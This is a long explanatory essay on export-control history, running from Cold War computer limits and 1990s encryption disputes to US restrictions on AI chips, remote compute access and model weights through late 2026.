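A government publishes a control list that describes items by technical measurements, such as the speed of a computer or the accuracy of a machine tool. An exporter checks whether its product is on the list and whether the destination requires a licence. If a licence is required, the firm applies, and officials consider who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the product. They can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a later inspection. A firm does not need to apply if its sale falls under a licence exception, which covers sales that officials have decided in advance to allow.

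One country's export controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same product elsewhere. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Members shared one list of controlled goods, and any of them could block another's sale. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, judge that CoCom's effect became clear when the Eastern bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how poor its technology was. Central planning would have held Soviet industry back anyway, so CoCom was not the only cause. Firms also evaded the rules. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for submarine propellers after describing them to Japanese officials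 as a simpler model.

CoCom closed in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is looser. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and report some of their sales and refusals to one another, but each government decides its own licences, so one member can sell what another has refused to sell.

### A limit that kept moving

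American officials measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer and needed a licence. By late 1997 many ordinary personal computers were faster than that.

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while buyers in tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could get almost nothing. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Without a licence, civilian buyers there could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers could import computers of up to 2,000. The government then raised these limits repeatedly (see, for example, Federal Register, 1999; *Revisions to License Exception CTP*, Federal Register,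 2000).

| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (definition of a supercomputer) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (definition of a supercomputer) |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | Tier 3: 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | Tier 3: 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers |
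| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 |

Separate limits for civilian and military buyers work only if officials know who has each machine. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. In China, a military research institute in Changsha acquired a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor, and the machine was returned to the United States in November 1997. In January 2002 an American official told Congress that about 700 inspections of exported machines were overdue, though some concerned computers so old that they no longer needed a licence.

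The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the changes several times and was rarely satisfied. Officials usually justified a higher limit by arguing that such computers were already too common to control. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 study, the evidence did not support this for machines above 2,000 MTOPS. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries, and the computers that Russia, China and India built themselves seemed limited. In 2000 GAO complained that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

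The last of these increases had the weakest support. President George W. Bush's administration justified the jump to 190,000 MTOPS with a forecast that servers containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be common by early 2002. For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten manufacturers the administration had named, and only one, Unisys, was making such a server that May. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. Congress also required an analysis of what armies could do with computers whose performance fell between the old and new limits, but the auditors found little of this analysis in the administration's report.

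GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole control system ineffective because it covered only individual machines. A buyer could link many computers that needed no licence into a cluster, and people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit for one machine was 28,000. An Indian facility on the American list of suspected weapons developers was advertising its own clusters. The State Department later argued that clustering had made control impossible, but a Pentagon analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single fast machine.

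A cluster can best replace a supercomputer when a calculation splits into independent parts, because each computer can then work alone. If the parts must keep exchanging results, the machines spend much of their time waiting for one another. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. The controls could therefore keep the best single machines scarce for a while, but not large amounts of computing power. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and removed the special section of its rules on high-performance computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

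### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Suppose that officials set a limit at k times the speed of the chips in consumer computers, and that consumer chips double in speed every 18 months. This is a popular version of Moore's law, which originally concerned the number of components on a chip. Then:

years until consumer chips reach the limit = 1.5 × log₂(k)

The number of doublings needed for a k-fold increase is the base-2 logarithm of k. Consumer chips reach a limit set ten times above them after about 3.3 doublings, or five years, since three doublings give a factor of 8 and four give 16. Setting the limit twice as high adds only 18 months.

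If a typical personal computer ran at about 195 MTOPS in 1997, the computer controls' tier 3 civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was roughly 36 times higher. That is 5.2 doublings, so at 18 months per doubling, consumer machines should have reached the limit in nearly eight years, around 2005. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The same calculation applies to any fixed performance limit, including those on AI chips.

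Clustering greatly shortens the useful life of a limit on computer speed. If officials set the limit at ten times the speed of a consumer machine, ten such machines working together perfectly would match it that same day. Real clusters lose some speed, so they would need only a few more machines.

Faster consumer chips explain only part of the increase. In the eight years to January 2002, the limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, or 974 times, while a doubling every 18 months would have made chips about 40 times faster. By the end, officials were basing the limit on servers with 32 processors rather than on desktop computers. Industry representatives had told them that China was the important long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed the same.

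### The PlayStation 2

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in a month. In April, the news agency Kyodo reported that it had become the first games console to fall under Japan's export controls, according to Widescreen Review. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported that the console could process detailed images quickly, as missile guidance systems must. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) adds that the trade ministry had already required a permit in March because of the console's encryption.

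Japan's export rule for the PlayStation 2 covered shipments worth more than 50,000 yen. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad without permission but needed permission for two, according to Make Tech Easier. Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and it described the rest as extra paperwork. The ministry simplified the procedure within days. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quotes the trade minister as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product."

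The Japanese rule is often confused with a separate story that Iraq was stockpiling PlayStation 2 consoles. In December 2000 the American website WorldNetDaily, citing unnamed intelligence sources, claimed that Iraq had bought about 4,000 of them to build a military computer. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and the Japanese rule came eight months earlier and had nothing to do with Iraq. The claim was also technically doubtful, because Sony had not yet released the kit that let owners run Linux on the console. Such a machine was plausible in principle, since researchers at the University of Illinois linked about 70 of the consoles in 2003, several years before the Air Force built its larger cluster from the PlayStation 3.

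### Cryptographers against the NSA

Encryption is mathematics, so customs officers cannot stop it as they can a computer, and the first disputes about it concerned research papers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own communications, had employed most of the country's encryption experts since the Second World War. In the 1970s banks and other businesses began sending sensitive data between computers, and university researchers started studying encryption.

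The US government wanted a standard cipher for civilians. IBM designed one, the NSA reviewed it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its key was 56 bits (ones and zeros) long, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that an intelligence agency could build a $20 million machine that would try every key in about a day. They suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher that it could break but others could not.

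A Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was adequate for DES, but had not tampered with the design. Some critics remained suspicious of the cipher's internal tables, which IBM had changed without a public explanation. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking such ciphers, which DES resisted unusually well. One of IBM's designers later revealed that the company had known of the method by 1974 and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. The agency had accepted a cipher with a strong structure, but the short key left it most vulnerable to whoever had the most powerful computers.

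Diffie and Hellman caused the NSA more trouble in 1976 with public-key cryptography. In older ciphers the sender and receiver share one secret key, so they have to exchange it safely first. Public-key methods let strangers communicate secretly without that exchange. Three MIT researchers designed the best-known version, RSA, in 1977. In RSA, the receiver multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble it. No one knew a practical way to work out the primes from the product if it was large enough.

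Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, found the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. The idea therefore has a military origin, although civilians reinvented it without drawing on GCHQ's work.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing privately, warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that publishing encryption research might break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyers advised Martin Hellman to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October, since the university could more easily defend a professor. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The order made it a crime for him to discuss his invention, and the government withdrew it after protests. That year Justice Department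 lawyers advised that using the arms rules to block publication of unclassified research was unconstitutional.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send papers to the agency before publication and consider its objections. Davida, a panel member, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the system had no legal force, and open research on cryptography kept growing.

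### PGP, Clipper and the courts

American law listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In the 1990s, officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer trying a million keys a second could try every 40-bit key in 13 days but would need about 2,300 years for 56-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

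Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It gave anyone with a personal computer encryption that no government was known to be able to break. Friends posted it on the internet, and it had spread abroad within days. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for almost three years for exporting a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code as a book. Books were exempt from the rules, so supporters could legally export later versions on paper and scan them into a computer in Europe. The State Department had already ruled that a textbook by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier could be exported but that a floppy disk containing the code printed in it could not.

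In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen to them. Each chip contained a secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Every call carried a short block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's own key in encrypted form. Police could combine the two halves to recover the call's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories found that a caller could prevent this by sending a false block. The receiving chip checked the block with a code of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. A lack of commercial demand was a bigger obstacle, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American agencies could decrypt. The project had ended by 1996.

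The controls were also threatened in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he would need an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is constitutionally protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion and decided to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent, but it gave officials a good reason to change the rules themselves.

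The U.S. government relaxed its export controls on encryption over a little more than three years. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system in which a third party would keep a copy of users' keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil-liberties group that had backed Bernstein, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, about an eightieth of the price Diffie and Hellman had estimated. Officials dropped the key-recovery condition that September, and in January 2000 they allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most non-government customers abroad after a technical review. Programmers could post free source code online after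 notifying the government.

### Why the controls failed, and what they bought

Copying software costs almost nothing and needs no factory, so one leak was enough to make PGP available everywhere. The knowledge needed to write encryption software was also public, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. Controls on chips can rely on the small number of firms able to make them, but encryption was not limited to a few producers.

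As commerce moved online, restrictions aimed at spies and soldiers also began to affect shoppers. Online stores needed encryption that customers would trust with their credit card numbers, and American companies did not want to offer foreigners weaker encryption than their rivals sold. Banks had received special treatment for years because almost everyone accepted that they needed strong encryption. Once millions of businesses had the same need, that treatment became the norm.

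Officials nevertheless argued that the controls had gained them time. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak defaults left much of the world's traffic readable for longer. The National Research Council's 1996 study *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but recommended relaxing them. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director from 1999, later said that the agency had lost the fight over Clipper and then found other ways to collect intelligence, including from records of who contacted whom. His account is at least as much evidence that the NSA could do without the controls as that they had been worth having. The value of the intelligence the controls preserved is secret, so outsiders cannot compare it with the harm they did.

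Some of the harm from these restrictions appeared years later. Many websites still supported the deliberately weak "export-grade" keys after the law no longer required them. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make a browser and a website use one of these keys, then break it with about $100 of rented computing. The weakness affected Americans as much as foreigners.

In *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*, Reppy proposed limiting export controls to a few highly dangerous technologies. The history of encryption controls supports this advice for products that customers everywhere want, though controls would also have to be enforceable.

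### The dispute returns in 2026

Artificial intelligence has reopened the older argument about research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with one of its models. One weakened a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither affected a system in use.

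While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, and reported them to the government. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The agency warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted information to read later, according to the advisory quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and told readers to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used public-key methods, were affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research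 presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had named the standards involved, or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports and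 said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. But they defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones. They planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

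They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings with care, but objects to slowing the discoveries. People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies have an interest in avoiding restrictions, but the earlier history gives the argument some independent support.

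That history also suggests how long a secret might last. RSA was published about four years after a GCHQ mathematician had found the same method, and the attack that IBM knew of by 1974 went unpublished for 16 years. In 2026 two companies found weaknesses independently, within months of each other. If other laboratories are close behind, a pause in American research would protect the old cryptography only briefly, and might leave defenders less informed than attackers.

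A short delay could still be worth more now than it was in the 1990s. Officials then wanted foreigners to keep using weak encryption, and every year of delay left somebody exposed. Officials now want everyone to replace the weak methods, and keeping an attack secret while banks and governments do so protects those that have not finished. That is a reason to withhold the details of an attack, as the companies have done, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for other attacks, because defenders need to know which methods to replace.

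## Can AI be controlled through its chips?

AI models are as easy to copy as encryption software. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and researchers have published many of the methods for training one. Chips are much harder to copy or hide, and the leading models need many of them. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at full speed, would take almost four months to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold American regulators set in 2025 to identify the most advanced models. The US government has therefore tried since October 2022 to hold back Chinese AI mainly by restricting chips.

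*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, suits regulation because officials can measure it before a model exists. Tests of a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. The paper also identifies chokepoints where chips are manufactured, sold and rented out. It aims for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs, which would bind American companies too, whereas the US government uses the same chokepoints to keep China behind.

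Only a few companies control those chokepoints. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. The most advanced production needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory. China is therefore in the position that Ding and Dafoe call dependency. Since many of these companies are outside the United States, American officials rely on the "foreign direct product" rule to claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own limits on exports of chipmaking machines in 2023.

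### How a gaming card came under a security rule

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began to require licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials would normally refuse licences for the chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) gives the reason as China's plan to use AI to surpass American military capabilities. BIS did not give long notice because six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

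The 2022 limit covered only chips that calculated quickly and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Slow links make it harder to train a large model on many chips, just as they hampered the computer clusters of the 1990s. Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 still calculated as fast as the H100. TechSpot reported that BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, which brought both chips under export controls.

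BIS kept a measure of calculating speed, now called total processing performance (TPP):

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Multiplying by the number of bits makes different kinds of calculation comparable, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's older A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit.

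A data centre could get round a limit on each chip by buying a larger number of small chips, so BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. The strictest control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, puts the H100 almost ten times over the threshold. That fits the 1,600 threshold, since the H100's TPP is only 3.3 times the higher threshold of 4,800.

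BIS exempted chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, can do about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 330 × 16, or 5,280. Its neural-network units were meant to sharpen game images and generate extra frames. The card was the only product on Nvidia's list of restricted items not meant for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Restricts Shipments of GeForce RTX 4090 to China, Other Countries*. Japan's export controls had covered the PlayStation 2 in a similar way, because it met a technical threshold that applied regardless of who would buy it.

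BIS offered sellers of such cards a lighter procedure, in which they notified the bureau and waited 25 days to learn whether they could proceed. Nvidia also designed a slower card for China, the RTX 4090D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reports that the card was not affected by a separate limit on whole computers, which uses the measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006. Nvidia's H20, made for data centres, had a TPP of 2,368 because tighter rules began at 2,400.

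These products are a normal result of a numerical limit, and chipmakers broke no law by designing them. The limits can also cover products that officials did not have in mind. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has compared more than 900 chips with the criteria. CSET's *A Growing Yard* warns that general-purpose processors, which run ordinary servers, would need licences if they crossed the thresholds, although BIS apparently had not meant to control them or had not expected them to become so fast.

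### The rule that also covered model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls to most of the world. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, countries such as China could buy almost nothing, and everyone else faced a cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small buyers could get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the bureau's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025).

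The AI Diffusion Rule also put model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on the American control list for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but left out open-weight models because anyone could already download them. Without such a control, a company could train a model on chips that China could not buy and then send China the weights. A control on weights depends on the developer keeping them secret, because one theft or leak would put copies beyond the government's reach, as happened with PGP.

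The chip industry and several partner countries opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, although the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted in its formal comments that export controls were an important security tool. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

Since November 2023, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains, so when the rule was withdrawn, exporters could wonder whether the requirement had lapsed too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell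 chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. On 31 May 2026 BIS told exporters that the requirement still applied. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had, so the guidance could not undo earlier sales.

### Selling to China again

The administration also changed its mind about direct sales. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200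 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulations in January. Officials would judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP ceiling was more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence. Exporters had to show that sales would not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export.

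By November 2026, the main concern was Chinese companies renting chips in other countries, which required no imports. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and reported that some of the chips may have gone to China.

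The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries a significant amount of compute. Existing providers had 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites. BIS also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

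| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling China a chip below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Officials decide case by case, subject to volume, supply and testing conditions |
| Selling China a faster chip | Officials normally refuse |
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Officials normally refuse |
| Supplying a data centre that gives firms from embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP | Officials decide case by case |
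| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The seller needs a licence, unless an American company is the customer and the seller reports the sale |
| Sending model weights abroad | No entry on the control list specifically covers them |

The 12 million TPP threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is far too few for the largest training runs, but the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying its January 2025 reasoning model, took only about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A customer with 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. The threshold therefore restricts Chinese companies that want to compete at the frontier much more than those content to match models from two years earlier.

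### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than they would like. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The size of the shortage is uncertain because any estimate depends heavily on how many chips were bought illegally.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. Even so, the middle estimate is large compared with China's own production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would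 make at most 200,000 that year. Other analysts expected many more, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.

On paper, Huawei's 910C calculates about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H100, which was released in 2022. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which lacks ASML's most advanced machines. It also obtained chips from TSMC through an intermediary until TSMC cut off the supply in 2024. Controls on manufacturing equipment may therefore matter more in the long run than controls on chips, since a single machine can make many thousands of chips.

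IFP forecast that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if the government banned all sales and nobody smuggled chips. It estimated that selling the B30A, a Chinese version of a Blackwell chip, would have cut that lead to less than four times. For unrestricted H200 sales, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* forecast a lead of between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how quickly developers adopt a 4-bit number format. The government's volume limits on the H200 make sales smaller than in the unrestricted case.

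A lead in compute does not translate directly into a lead in models. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If compute were the only difference between two countries, the lag would be roughly:

months behind = 8 × log₂(compute lead)

A tenfold lead would then amount to about 27 months. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were only months behind the best commercial ones. Either Chinese companies put more of their compute into training than we would expect from the totals, or they learn a great deal from American models and published research, and both are probably true.

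*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and turns their choices into ratings. If the leading models score about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means people prefer the American model in roughly 56 of every 100 comparisons. But many everyday questions are too easy to show differences between strong models, and the ranking leaves out models that companies have not released. The small gap is evidence that Chinese chatbots are nearly as pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that Chinese models are nearly as good at difficult scientific or military work.

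### Training a model and running it

Training uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months, and the chips need fast links between them. Running a finished model is much less demanding. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Their combined TPP is about 127,000, or 1 per cent of the threshold for foreign data centres. A company serving millions of customers would need far more chips, but it could divide the work among many separate machines.

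Memory speed often matters more than calculation speed when a model is running, because the chip has to read the weights again for each word it produces. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, and IFP judges it better at running models. TPP does not measure memory. This was a weakness of the 2023 limits, since the H20 had little calculating power but fast memory. The memory limit in the January 2026 rule partly corrects this weakness.

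Huawei's chips are also more useful for running models than for training them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Chip controls are therefore likely to delay China's best models more than its use of existing ones. They can limit how many people or AI agents use a model at once, which affects a whole economy. But an army needs only a small part of a country's compute to sort intelligence reports with a model, and even less to recognise vehicles in drone video.

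### Arguments for and against the controls

Supporters of export controls argue that even a temporary lead is valuable if AI is improving quickly, because the side with more compute can run more experiments and more agents. They add that selling chips to China can leave fewer for everyone else. IFP points out that older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory and production capacity, which is why the January 2026 rule requires exporters to show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones.

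Critics reply that the controls cost American companies money they would spend on research. China brought Nvidia about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. Yet Nvidia's total revenue rose by more than half the following year, because other customers were buying nearly everything it could make. The loss to research has therefore been small so far, but it would grow if demand elsewhere fell and left Nvidia with chips it could not sell.

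The argument about Chinese substitutes is harder to answer. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress warned BIS that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap American companies left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and had tried to keep the controls narrow, which does not really answer the objection. A better reply is that China was already trying to replace foreign technology under its 2015 industrial plan, "Made in China 2025." But Chinese technology companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, partly because their engineers used its CUDA software, and the controls gave them a strong reason to try Huawei's. The controls have probably sped up China's chip design while slowing its chip manufacturing, and manufacturing currently limits China more than design does.

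Selling the H200 is a poor way to keep Chinese companies from switching to domestic chips if the Chinese government wants them to switch anyway, as its response to the H20 suggests. American policy has also changed so often that a Chinese company planning a data centre would be unwise to count on American chips, whatever the current rule permits.

China has responded with export controls of its own. It mines or refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which are used in chips, radar and magnets. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In 2025 it imposed much wider controls on rare earths, partly in response to American tariffs. That November the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended its newest restrictions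 for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it.

Supporters of the chip controls can answer that new mines and refineries will reduce this dependence, and that China might have used its minerals as leverage in any trade dispute. But refineries take years to build, and the United States did give up a control to get the minerals flowing. China's response limited how far Washington could extend the chip controls without harming other parts of the US economy, though it did not show that the controls were a mistake.

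### Models that anyone can copy

Once a company publishes a model's weights, chip controls can affect only how many people run it and how fast. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce that in China. Users of an open-weight model also don't have to repeat the original training run, which is the stage chip controls restrict most.

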